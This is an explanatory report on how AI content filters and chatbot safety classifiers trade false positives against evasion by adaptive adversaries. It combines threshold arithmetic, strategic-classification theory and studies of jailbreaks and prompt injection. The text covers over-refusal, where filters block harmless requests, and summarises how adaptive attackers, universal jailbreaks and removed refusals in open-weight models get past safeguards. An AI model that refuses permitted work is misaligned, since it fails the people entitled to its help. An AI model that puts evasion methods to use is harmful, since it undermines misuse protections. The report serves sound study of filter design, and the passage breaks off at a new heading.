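# Who bears the false positives when adversaries adapt faster than AI filters

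## What is a false positive, and how can adversaries make it more common?

An AI filter is an automated step that can block, remove, refuse or reroute something a person sends. Social media companies filter posts, and chatbot companies filter users' requests and often the chatbot's replies. Some filters are safety classifiers, which are models separate from the one that answers and label a message or reply as allowed or not allowed. In other cases, the answering model itself has learned in training to refuse some requests. A false positive is a harmless message or request that the filter treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through.

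Spammers, harassers and people who want a chatbot's help with a cyberattack can watch what a filter stops and change what they send next. One worry is that adversaries will learn to get around the filter, the company will make it stricter, and the stricter filter will mainly stop ordinary people who meant no harm and don't know how to reword what they send. The adversaries would then be causing false positives that affect other people.

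### Scores and thresholds

A classifier usually produces a number, which somebody has to turn into a decision. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses spam as its example. The model gives each email a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the email is spam, and the developer picks a threshold above which the filter acts. With a threshold of 0.75, an email that scores 0.8 goes to the spam folder and one that scores 0.6 reaches the inbox. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, both go to spam. If the second email is a real message from a landlord, the change that catches more spam elsewhere also keeps this message out of its recipient's inbox.

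The trade-off exists because the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described it for software that watches computer systems for break-ins. A detector that calls every event an intrusion misses no intrusions but raises a false alarm on every harmless event. Adversaries adapt by varying their attacks, and Axelsson noted that making an attack pattern more general to catch more variations immediately increases the risk of false alarms.

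How much a stricter setting costs depends on how close the harmless material lies to the harmful. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested an openly available safety classifier, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, on harmless sentences in eleven languages. When they counted only its "Unsafe" label as a flag, it flagged 40–50% of the harmless sentences in ten of the languages. When they also counted its milder label, "Controversial", the figure rose to 78–85%. These are bad numbers partly by design: the test suites consist of sentences that resemble hate speech, such as people quoting abuse in order to condemn it, and the classifier's makers built it to judge requests to chatbots. Ordinary traffic would look much better. (All three authors run or advise a company that sells a different approach to detection, though the models and test suites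 are public.)

A company can also improve the classifier itself, so that the scores overlap less. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters for language models, found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of resistance to attack. But building a better classifier takes longer than changing a threshold, which a company can do in an afternoon.

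### What happens to the person who gets stopped

The mildest outcome of a false positive is the loss of one message, as when a platform removes a post or a classifier blocks a reply. When a reply from one of OpenAI's models is blocked, the user sees the notice "This content can't be shown". A language model can also refuse in its own words, which at least gives the user something to respond to.

Some companies instead use a fallback, where a less capable model handles the flagged request. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, works this way, and Anthropic called the result "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is probably right for someone asking what a blood test means, but the fallback is not much different from a refusal for someone who chose the stronger model because the weaker one had already failed. If the request was legitimate, the fallback still counts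 as a false positive.

Account restrictions have the widest effect because they outlast the message that triggered them. If OpenAI's systems rate many of an account's cybersecurity or biology requests as risky, the company may temporarily run extra checks on every request from that account, whatever the subject. Businesses that build products on its models face harsher restrictions. OpenAI responds to repeated high-risk requests with an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually past seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. OpenAI can also block one of the business's individual users and, according to its documentation, cannot currently undo such a block.

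Errors at this level are hard to count. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but that rate doesn't show what share of all bans were mistaken, because most banned users, innocent or not, never appealed, and the total includes bans for things like using the service from an unsupported region.

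### Why rare harm makes most flags wrong

Four quantities describe how a filter performs. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before any filtering. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the filter stops. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it stops. Precision is the share of stopped items that really are harmful. The first three fix the last:

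precision = (base rate × catch rate) / (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95 of those and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000. Of the roughly 5,095 conversations the filter stops, only 95 are malicious, so its precision is about 2%.

Now half of the malicious users find a way to disguise their requests, and the filter catches only about one in ten of the disguised requests. The total caught falls to about 52. The operator notices and lowers the threshold, which brings the total back up to 75 but raises the false positive rate to 3%.

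| Stage (invented figures) | Malicious conversations caught, of 100 | Harmless conversations stopped per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone adapts | 95 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Half the malicious users adapt | about 52 | about 5,000 | about 1% |
| The operator lowers the threshold | 75 | about 30,000 | about 0.25% |

The operator ends up catching 20 fewer malicious conversations than at the start and stopping six times as many harmless ones. For each additional malicious conversation caught at the last step, the filter stops a little over a thousand more harmless ones. If the errors fell at random, an honest person who has one conversation a day would have about a 14% chance of being stopped at least once in a month at the old setting, and about a 60% chance at the new one.

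Whether this tradeoff is justified depends on what the 23 extra catches prevent. Interrupting a thousand conversations is easily justified if it stops a biological weapon, but not if it only stops a rude poem. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this kind of reason, describing the possible harm from misuse in that field as catastrophic. The jump from 0.5% to 3% is also an assumption, and a better classifier might achieve the same recovery with far fewer false positives.

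The low precision at the start does not depend on that assumption about adversaries. Axelsson reached the same 2% with a hypothetical computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. A detector that catches every break-in and wrongly flags one harmless record in a thousand would have a precision of around 2%. Raising that to two thirds would require a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. Axelsson worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. An automated filter acts on every flag without involving an officer, so its false alarms waste the time of the people it stops.

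Laboratory scores can hide this. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the invented filter's precision would be above 99%. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, also calculates precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even 1% is a hundred times the base rate in the example.

Large platforms report much higher precision than 2%, though. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from what the filters look for. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter and on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, so a combined figure mostly describes spam. Where harmful material is plentiful,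 even a mediocre filter is usually right when it acts. The denominator also matters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that less than 0.1% of all content was wrongly removed in one quarter of 2025. People produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items that quarter, so this figure is compatible with a very large number of mistakes, and with around one removal in eleven being wrong.

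### The people on either side of the filter

Adaptive adversaries are people who change their attempts in response to the filter. Against a language model, they write jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make it give help that it should refuse, or they disguise the request. Anthropic describes sophisticated actors who make dangerous biological tasks look like ordinary research. Careless misusers also want something harmful, but they ask for it plainly and don't persist. In the invented example, they are the half who never adapted, and the filter still catches nearly all of them, so it may be worth having even if determined people can beat it.

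Honest users also differ in how easily they can get past a block. OpenAI suggests that people whose permitted request was blocked try again with a narrower scope, a defensive or preventive purpose, and no more technical detail than the purpose needs. A security engineer who has seen the notice before can do that in a minute, but an unsophisticated user may not know that rewording is possible or which words caused the block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a block can also come from content the user never typed, because the checks on Fable 5 also read files, web search results and the model's stored memory.

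Provoked users are people whose flagged messages respond to someone else's attack or baiting. A filter that scores one message at a time evaluates the insult in the reply without the messages that came before it. The reply may break the rule as written, so whether it counts as a false positive depends on whether the rule allows for context.

False negatives also harm third parties who may never use the service, such as the target of the harassment or the hospital whose network the attacker gets into. But the people harmed by false negatives can also be the ones who are wrongly blocked. PolyGuard, one of the classifiers that Sabadin and colleagues tested, flagged 69% of harmless test sentences in Arabic, the highest share for any of the eleven languages. It also missed 16% of the implicitly hateful Arabic sentences, a higher share than in any other language except Hindi written in Latin script.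 A low false positive rate can mislead if it is considered alone. A keyword list in the same study flagged no Hindi sentences at all, whether harmless or hateful.

### Four claims that can come apart

The worry about adversaries and ordinary users bundles together four claims:

1. Adversaries change what they send, and more harmful material gets past the filter as a result.
2. Operators respond by tightening, with lower thresholds or broader rules.
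3. The errors that tightening adds fall on honest users.
4. Those errors fall unevenly, with unsophisticated and provoked users taking more than their share.

Evasion, filter tightening and a rise in false positives can each happen without the others. An operator whose filter is evaded can accept the loss, ban the accounts involved or train the classifier on the new trick instead of tightening the filter. Operators can also tighten a filter before anyone evades it, as Anthropic did when it set its broad biology filter before the public could attack Fable 5. False positives can also jump without an adversary. According to Meta, a bug briefly more than doubled them in late 2025.

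Still, companies do report that tightening filters in response to attacks can produce more false positives. Meta lists adversarial attacks among the events that can temporarily raise enforcement and, with it, false positives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers" to meet new threats. In the clearest case, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after researchers at Amazon found a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. These statements establish that attacks can lead to more false positives, but not how often this happens or how many honest users it has affected.

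The claim about honest users is almost a matter of arithmetic when harm is rare and the tightening is broad. In the invented example, all but 23 of the roughly 25,000 additional conversations the filter stops are harmless. But if attackers have to include something that hardly anyone else writes, such as a long passage of scrambled text, a narrow rule can target that and leave nearly everyone else alone.

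The claim that false positives fall unevenly across groups needs the most care, because it can be true of a filter that has never been attacked. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports false positive rates of 1.5% on one set of general chemistry questions and 26% on a set of much harder ones. This difference would hurt working chemists most, although novices are usually assumed to be the ones affected. To attribute the unevenness to adversaries, one would have to show that the gap between groups widens when an operator tightens its filter in response to an attack. That requires error rates for each group before and after the change, but the figures from Meta and Anthropic on precision, bans and appeals are totals for all users.

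## How well do filters hold against adversaries who adapt?

Filters do much worse against attackers who adapt than against the lists of known attacks that developers often test them on. How much worse depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and on which company made the model, because by 2026 some leading models were far harder to break than others.

### Why a fixed test makes a filter look stronger than it is

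In a static test, researchers collect attacks that worked in the past, run them against a filter and report the evasion rate, the share of harmful attempts that get past it. This doesn't reflect the order of events in practice, where a company has to deploy its filter first and attackers can then watch what it blocks. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after observing it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models AI attack and defence in this way.

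A static test measures the average rate at which a fixed list of attacks gets past a filter. An attacker with time to experiment looks for the attack with the highest success rate among everything they could send, including attacks not on the list. That rate can't be lower than the average, so the static result is only a lower bound on what a good enough attacker could achieve, and a developer can't tell from it how much higher the real figure is. The gap is likely to be larger if the developer also trained the filter on similar attacks.

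Static tests can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on one fixed set of high-risk biology attacks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. But OpenAI had generated the set with attacker models meant to break GPT models, and it expected the older ones to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the high score more believable. The prompts don't adapt to Astra's answers, but OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that do, and Astra beat its predecessors there too.

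Success rates for single attempts are similarly misleading. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* looked at developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7% per try would produce that result, since 1 − 0.93^10 is about 0.52.

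### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and chose an attack for each that they thought would work. Most of the defences were originally reported to have evasion rates near zero, but most had rates above 90% against attackers who adapted. Against two defences that work by changing the model's prompt, a benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

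Four of the 12 were safety classifiers. Adaptive attacks got past three of them, including Google's commercial service Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Combining several didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful messages did not look harmful, and Nasr and colleagues say the classifiers could not have flagged them without also stopping significantly more harmless text.

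The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. A test counted as broken if any contestant broke it, so the 100% success rate is good evidence that the defences had holes but weak evidence of what an average contestant could do.

The study has other limits. It tested whether anyone could break these defences and deliberately left aside how hard that would be. The attackers had a lot of computing power, and in the automated tests of classifiers they also received the classifier's confidence score, which an ordinary chatbot user never sees. Most of the defences were research proposals or small free tools, rather than the layers of protection around a leading chatbot. The team also followed each defence's original test procedure, so the scores can't be used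 to rank the defences.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also got past classifiers that leading companies had deployed.

### What filters do catch

Jailbreak studies often test models without filters, which exaggerates the danger. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a range of published jailbreaks against models with six different filters added. At least one filter detected nearly all of the jailbreaks, including some that succeeded over 90% of the time against an unfiltered model.

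The "at least one filter" standard is generous, because PromptGuard, which had some of the highest detection rates, also flagged every harmless prompt in the study's test of false positives. An operator who blocked whatever any of the six filters flagged would therefore have blocked all of those harmless prompts. LlamaGuard and OpenAI's o3 model, working as a filter, are fairer examples. On plainly worded prompts, LlamaGuard caught 96% of the harmful ones and flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while o3 caught 99% and flagged 14%. The harmless prompts covered the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer false positives.

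Xin and colleagues also ran a small adaptive test, in which one automated attack took account of OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rounds it needed rose from about two to about three and a half. They conclude that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, but an extra round and a half is little work for a computer program. The filter's performance against the attack that ignored it is more impressive, because it stopped most attempts. The test covered one attack on one small model, and the team calls the analysis preliminary.

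Newer models show a similar split. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed disguises almost never worked any more. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several attempts. Anthropic also reports that its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

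### How much effort a bypass takes

Testers often look for a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says the institute had found one in every system it tested, but that doing so had come to take more work. The report compares biological misuse jailbreaks for two systems released six months apart. The older system took an expert 10 minutes using a publicly known technique, while the newer one took more than seven hours and a technique the testers had to invent. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

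This progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, the time needed to break different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. AISI also found that models were often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The level of protection seemed to depend mainly on how much work the company had put into its defences, and more capable models were not reliably better protected.

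Several tests from 2026 cover newer models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on AISI's work with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI described the institute's later work in its system card for GPT-5.6. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with its automated toolkit.

| Model | Tester | Result |
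|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | AISI | Universal jailbreak after six hours |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | AISI | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | FAR.AI | None found; estimated cost above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | $58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private testing firms | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

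GPT-5.6's safeguards seem to have held in one test and failed in the other, most likely because the testers simulated different kinds of attacker. AISI's experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' labels. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI let the institute switch off some protections to examine the others separately. FAR.AI's headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, and it found that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI also worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported. A skilled criminal without inside access would fall somewhere between these two kinds of attacker, but neither test measured how well the safeguards would hold against one.

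Similar caution applies to the clean result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own searches, which also had privileged access, found more jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. OpenAI says it added mitigations for them.

### Are adversaries really faster?

Experts with good feedback can find a new bypass in hours, and companies can sometimes fix a specific problem almost as quickly. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI needed no more than one business day to repair two flaws that US government testers had found in ChatGPT Agent, although these were ordinary software flaws and not weaknesses in a filter. In OpenAI's automated testing of GPT-5.6, the best universal jailbreak succeeded on 10% of cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI then reduced that to 0%.

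A company can fix each jailbreak quickly and still remain behind attackers, because blocking one attack does not block similar ones. AISI expected more testing of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had just fixed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* makes the general point that a defender may eventually stop each particular attack but never have complete coverage at any one time, because new attacks keep appearing.

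Defending also takes far more resources than attacking. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. The search had to find as many serious weaknesses as it could, while an attacker needs only one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

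Retraining may not be what slows defenders down. The 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* describes probes, small classifiers that read the answering model's internal activity, and says they take so little compute to train that a team can try several versions at once. But the team still needs people to attack the system regularly, because developers who rely on automated tests can end up with a filter that fits only those tests. Bugs in the surrounding software can also let harmful requests through even when the classifier works perfectly.

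Defenders have one advantage in speed. When a company runs the model on its own servers, a single fix applies to every attacker at once, and people who relied on the old trick have to find a new one. It is fair to say that experts who keep experimenting adapt faster than filters, but people who copy published jailbreaks probably don't, at least against the best-defended models.

A more robust system can also stop more honest users. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusals of benign requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. This comparison involves two different models, and OpenAI does not attribute the change to any particular attack. In OpenAI's tests on other sensitive subjects, which left out the separate filters,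 Astra refused harmless requests less often than its predecessor.

### What an evadable filter still achieves

Nasr and colleagues beat every classifier they tried, but still call classifiers useful for blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The results for LlamaGuard and o3 support this, since both caught nearly all of the undisguised harmful prompts, the kind careless misusers send. Attacking a filter doesn't show how many real misusers are careless, or how many give up after one refusal. On a weak system, a careless misuser needs little extra effort to succeed, since FAR.AI found working jailbreaks whose ingredients a person could collect with about fifteen minutes of searching.

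For more serious misuse, companies hope that repeated obstacles will make attackers give up. OpenAI argues that a major cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the difficulty grows exponentially if each one needs its own jailbreak. That depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the filter at each of 50 steps. If one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the attacker can retry each failed step, finishing takes about 56 attempts on average, which would hardly deter anyone. Much of the deterrent must then come from account bans and the risk of attracting attention. A universal jailbreak removes most of this deterrent because the same method works at every step, which is why OpenAI worries about universal jailbreaks more than single failures.

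A determined person can also switch to another model. FAR.AI expects attackers to try several until they find one that complies. That is plausible, but FAR.AI tested models and did not observe any attackers. The most obvious choice is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. AISI reports that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filter. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have.

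A filter on a commercial model can therefore deny a determined attacker only what that model does better than the unfiltered alternatives. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity takes this into account. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would rate as more severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

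AISI calls the remaining benefit an "adaptation buffer" because strong defences on the most capable models give society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer helps most when a new model can do something harmful that no open-weight model can, and it shrinks as open-weight models catch up. But unless the company loosens its filter, the filter keeps blocking the same honest requests even after determined attackers have found what they wanted elsewhere.

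## Why can a stricter filter cost honest users more than adversaries?

When a company makes its filter stricter, requests have to look more harmless to get through. This can hurt honest users more than adversaries if the adversaries are good at disguising requests and some honest users are not. The adversaries' requests usually look more harmful to begin with, but they need only a few more minutes to reword them, while an honest newcomer who can't work out what to change gives up.

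The research on this question consists mostly of theorems and simulations, and its usual examples are loans and university admissions. It can show under what conditions a stricter filter harms honest users more than adversaries, but not how often chatbots and social media platforms meet those conditions.

### People who adapt to a classifier

Strategic classification is the study of what happens when people change how they appear to a classifier to get a better decision. For example, a borrower might open extra credit lines to raise a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. A bank that expects this can demand a higher score from everyone.

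In this literature, a "positive" decision is an acceptance, such as approving a loan, so a "false negative" is a good borrower whom the bank turns down. This corresponds to a filter's false positive. The bar is a minimum probability of being acceptable, so raising it has the same effect as lowering the threshold on a harm score.

### Why catching more adversaries raises the burden on honest users

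The central result comes from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019). Applied to filters, the model represents a request by its features, x, which are everything the filter can see, such as the wording and the stated purpose. The label y is 1 if the request is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. The outcome likelihood, ℓ(x) = P(y = 1 | x), is the probability that a request with those features is harmless. The company publishes a filter f, which lets the request through if f(x) = 1.

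A person can change their features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Looking more suspicious costs nothing, while the cost of looking more harmless grows with the size of the change. These changes are cosmetic, so rewording a harmful request doesn't make it harmless. Getting through is worth 1, so a person who ends up at x′ gains f(x′) − c(x, x′), and their best response is the x′ that maximizes this gain. People who already get through change nothing, people who can pass the filter at a cost of 1 or less change just enough to do so, and everyone else gives up.

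The company cares about institutional utility, which is the share of requests it classifies correctly after everyone has responded. Milli and colleagues add a second measure, the social burden:

B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1, given y = 1]

The burden on honest users can be measured as the average effort people with harmless requests would need to get through the filter by the easiest route. This average includes people who would give up before making that much effort. The company's accuracy doesn't capture this effort. For example, under the scoring rule in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), accepting a deserving person who had to change their features first counts as a correct decision with zero loss.

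If nobody adapted, the most accurate bar would be 0.5, because requests above it are more likely to be harmless than harmful. This assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, and a company that considered one worse would start from a different bar. Once people adapt, a bar below 0.5 can't do better, because it lets through everyone who would pass at 0.5, plus others whose requests are more likely to be harmful than not. A higher bar can do better, because some people who start just below 0.5 will raise their scores enough to pass a bar set there. The best bar is the highest one that someone who starts at exactly 0.5 would still find worth the effort to reach. Everyone who starts above 0.5 can then get through, and everyone who starts below it gives up.

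Raising the filter's threshold never makes it easier for anyone to get through. If the change affects accuracy, it must stop some people who used to get through. The model assumes that any set of features could belong to a harmless request, so some of those people are honest, and their burden rises because getting through is now harder. Only a threshold above 0.5 can be more accurate than one at 0.5, so every gain in accuracy over that starting point increases the burden on honest users.

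Suppose, for example, that outcome likelihoods are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the burden of moving up by 0.25 equals the benefit of getting through. The best bar is then 0.75.

| Invented example | Bar at 0.5 | Bar at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69% | 75% |
| Harmful requests that get through | 56% | 25% |
| Harmless requests stopped | 6% | 25% |
| Social burden (1 = the value of getting through) | 0.17 | 0.56 |

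The stricter filter more than triples the burden on honest users, but it more than halves the number of harmful requests that get through. Half of all requests in this example are harmful, so the percentages would look very different on a real chatbot.

The theorem shows that a company that looks only at accuracy will ignore a cost it imposes on honest people. It doesn't show that this cost is higher for honest users than for adversaries. Everyone in the model faces the same costs, so an adversary who starts further from the bar always has a higher cost of reaching it than an honest user who starts closer. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against the cost to honest people, which would usually mean a bar somewhere between 0.5 and the most accurate one. They also suggest raising the bar gradually, because people need time to learn how to game a system. Their example is a group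 of self-published romance authors who used private chats to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

### What changes when some people can adapt more cheaply

Milli and colleagues also consider two groups of honest people who start from the same place, but one group finds every change κ times as burdensome as the other does. The gap between their burdens is then (κ − 1) times the burden of the less burdened group, so it grows whenever that burden does. With the figures in the table, a group that found changes twice as burdensome would have a burden of 0.33 at the lower bar and 1.13 at the higher one. At the higher bar, that group's average burden would exceed the value of getting through.

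A gap can also open when both groups find it equally hard to adapt, if one group's harmless requests look more suspicious from the start. Milli and colleagues give the example of job applicants who make grammatical mistakes because English isn't their first language, while a classifier treats the mistakes as a sign of carelessness. In about 300,000 US credit scores, they also found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When they simulated a stricter score threshold, the gap in burden widened. The simulation used real scores but relied on assumptions about how hard it is to raise them.

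*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines who is harmed by the errors that remain. In its model, each group contains both deserving and undeserving people, one group can adapt more easily than the other, and the company has to apply the same threshold to both groups.

Suppose that everyone who starts at 0.5 or above deserves to get through. Members of the low-cost group can move up by 0.25, and members of the high-cost group by only 0.125. The perfect bar would be 0.75 for the low-cost group and 0.625 for the high-cost group, so any sensible compromise lies between them. At a bar of 0.7, members of the low-cost group get through if they start at 0.45 or above, which includes some who don't deserve to. Members of the high-cost group have to start at 0.575 or above, so the filter stops some who deserve to get through.

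Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for every bar a rational company would choose, unless one bar suits both groups perfectly. For a filter, this means that all the false negatives come from the group that can adapt more easily, and all the false positives fall on the other group. If the first group is made up of people who know how to reword a request, the filter misses practised adversaries and stops honest newcomers.

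That is close to the original worry about filters, but it depends on who finds rewording easy. Honest security engineers may find it easy too, and careless misusers may find it hard. If rewording were harder for most adversaries than for most honest users, then by the same mathematics the filter's errors would favour honest users.

### A newcomer and several adversaries

A small example shows how much depends on the time people need to make their requests look more harmless. Suppose a filter rates each request from 0 to 1 by how harmless it looks. Honest requests start at 0.6 and adversaries' requests at 0.3. People differ in how long they need to raise their rating by 0.1, and everyone gives up if getting through would take more than 15 minutes. The company raises the rating needed to pass from 0.5 to 0.7.

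| Person (invented figures) | Minutes per 0.1 | Bar at 0.5 | Bar at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised honest user | 2 | Gets through at once | 2 minutes |
| Honest newcomer | 20 | Gets through at once | Gives up (would need 20) |
| Practised adversary | 1 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Middling adversary | 5 | 10 minutes | Gives up (would need 20) |
| Unpractised adversary | 10 | Gives up (would need 20) | Gives up (would need 40) |

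If all the adversaries are practised, the company gains almost nothing from the stricter bar, because each of them needs two more minutes to clear it. But the bar shuts newcomers out, and if half of the honest users are newcomers, the social burden rises from zero to 11 minutes.

If all the adversaries are unpractised, the stricter bar is also a bad idea, because the original bar already stopped them and the change only affects honest people.

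The stricter bar helps only against adversaries who need more than 3.75 but no more than 7.5 minutes for each 0.1. Before tightening a filter, a company would therefore want to know how many adversaries are in that range and how many honest users start below the new bar, and it can't get either number from an average evasion rate.

The example assumes everyone is equally patient, which probably makes the filter look better than it is. Someone planning a serious cyberattack may be willing to spend days trying, while someone with a quick question about cleaning products may not try twice. Universal jailbreaks also make each attempt take less effort for adversaries, while account bans make each attempt riskier.

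### Helping newcomers can backfire

Hu and colleagues found that an obvious remedy, making it easier to adapt for people who find it hard, can leave both them and the people who already adapt easily worse off.

In the paper's main example, the company's best bar without subsidies is about 0.40. That bar classifies everyone in the high-cost group correctly but lets through some undeserving members of the low-cost group. The company then offers to pay 44% of the high-cost group's expenses, which allows deserving members of that group to reach a higher bar. The company can now raise the bar to about 0.55 without rejecting many of them, and the undeserving members of the low-cost group no longer get through.

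The higher bar outweighs the subsidy. Deserving members of the subsidised group who start between 0.30 and 0.35 used to get through and no longer do. The others face a higher cost than before, even with the subsidy. For someone who starts at 0.35, the cost of getting through rises from about 0.47 to about 0.99, where 1 is the value of getting through. Members of the low-cost group also face a higher bar and get no subsidy, so only the company gains.

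Some of the low-cost group's loss matters less for filters, because it comes from blocking undeserving people, which is a filter's purpose. But honest experts also lose, and so do the newcomers the subsidy appeared to help.

Hu and colleagues note that subsidies don't always have this effect, and that a company can avoid it by not changing how it makes decisions when it introduces a subsidy. A chatbot company that taught newcomers how to reword blocked requests would cause the problem only if it tightened the filter in response.

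### How realistic are the assumptions?

The basic model assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly, which Milli and colleagues themselves doubt. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which an app paid participants if it guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who could see how the app weighed each behaviour tended to change the right behaviours, but by very different amounts. Those who couldn't see the weights often changed the wrong ones.

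Jagadeesan and colleagues compared many assumptions about how people behave, all of which ruled out people spending more on gaming a filter than acceptance is worth to them. The assumption that everyone games the filter perfectly and with full information led to the strictest bar and the highest social burden. A company that assumes its users are experts at gaming, when most are not, will therefore set a stricter bar than accuracy requires.

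They also found that a company may never settle on a bar if some people adapt and others never do. After the company raises the bar, the people just below it are those who don't adapt, and most of them are harmless. If the company retrains its filter on this data, it will lower the bar. Adversaries then get over the lower bar, and the next round of retraining raises it. The same request from an honest person who doesn't adapt would sometimes get through and sometimes be blocked.

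The effort needed to get past a filter can also change over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models this effort as a cost that depends on the classifier's past decisions. Something similar probably happens with jailbreaks. A published trick makes evasion almost effortless for anyone who finds it, until the company blocks it and evasion becomes harder again. A newcomer with a legitimate question is unlikely to have seen the trick in the meantime.

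Adapting to a filter takes time, and it can also make people's work worse. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) studies tools and habits for spotting AI-written text. People may edit text to avoid suspicion even when they wrote it themselves, for instance by removing words that readers associate with chatbots. In the paper's model, a detector can make some people's writing worse, even when it penalises a real flaw, because they give up AI help that would have improved the text in other ways. It can also lead some people to use AI more, because AI text becomes more attractive once they are already editing out the telltale signs. Chatbot filters could do similar hidden harm if honest users learn to ask vaguer questions and get less useful answers.

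### Would secrecy help?

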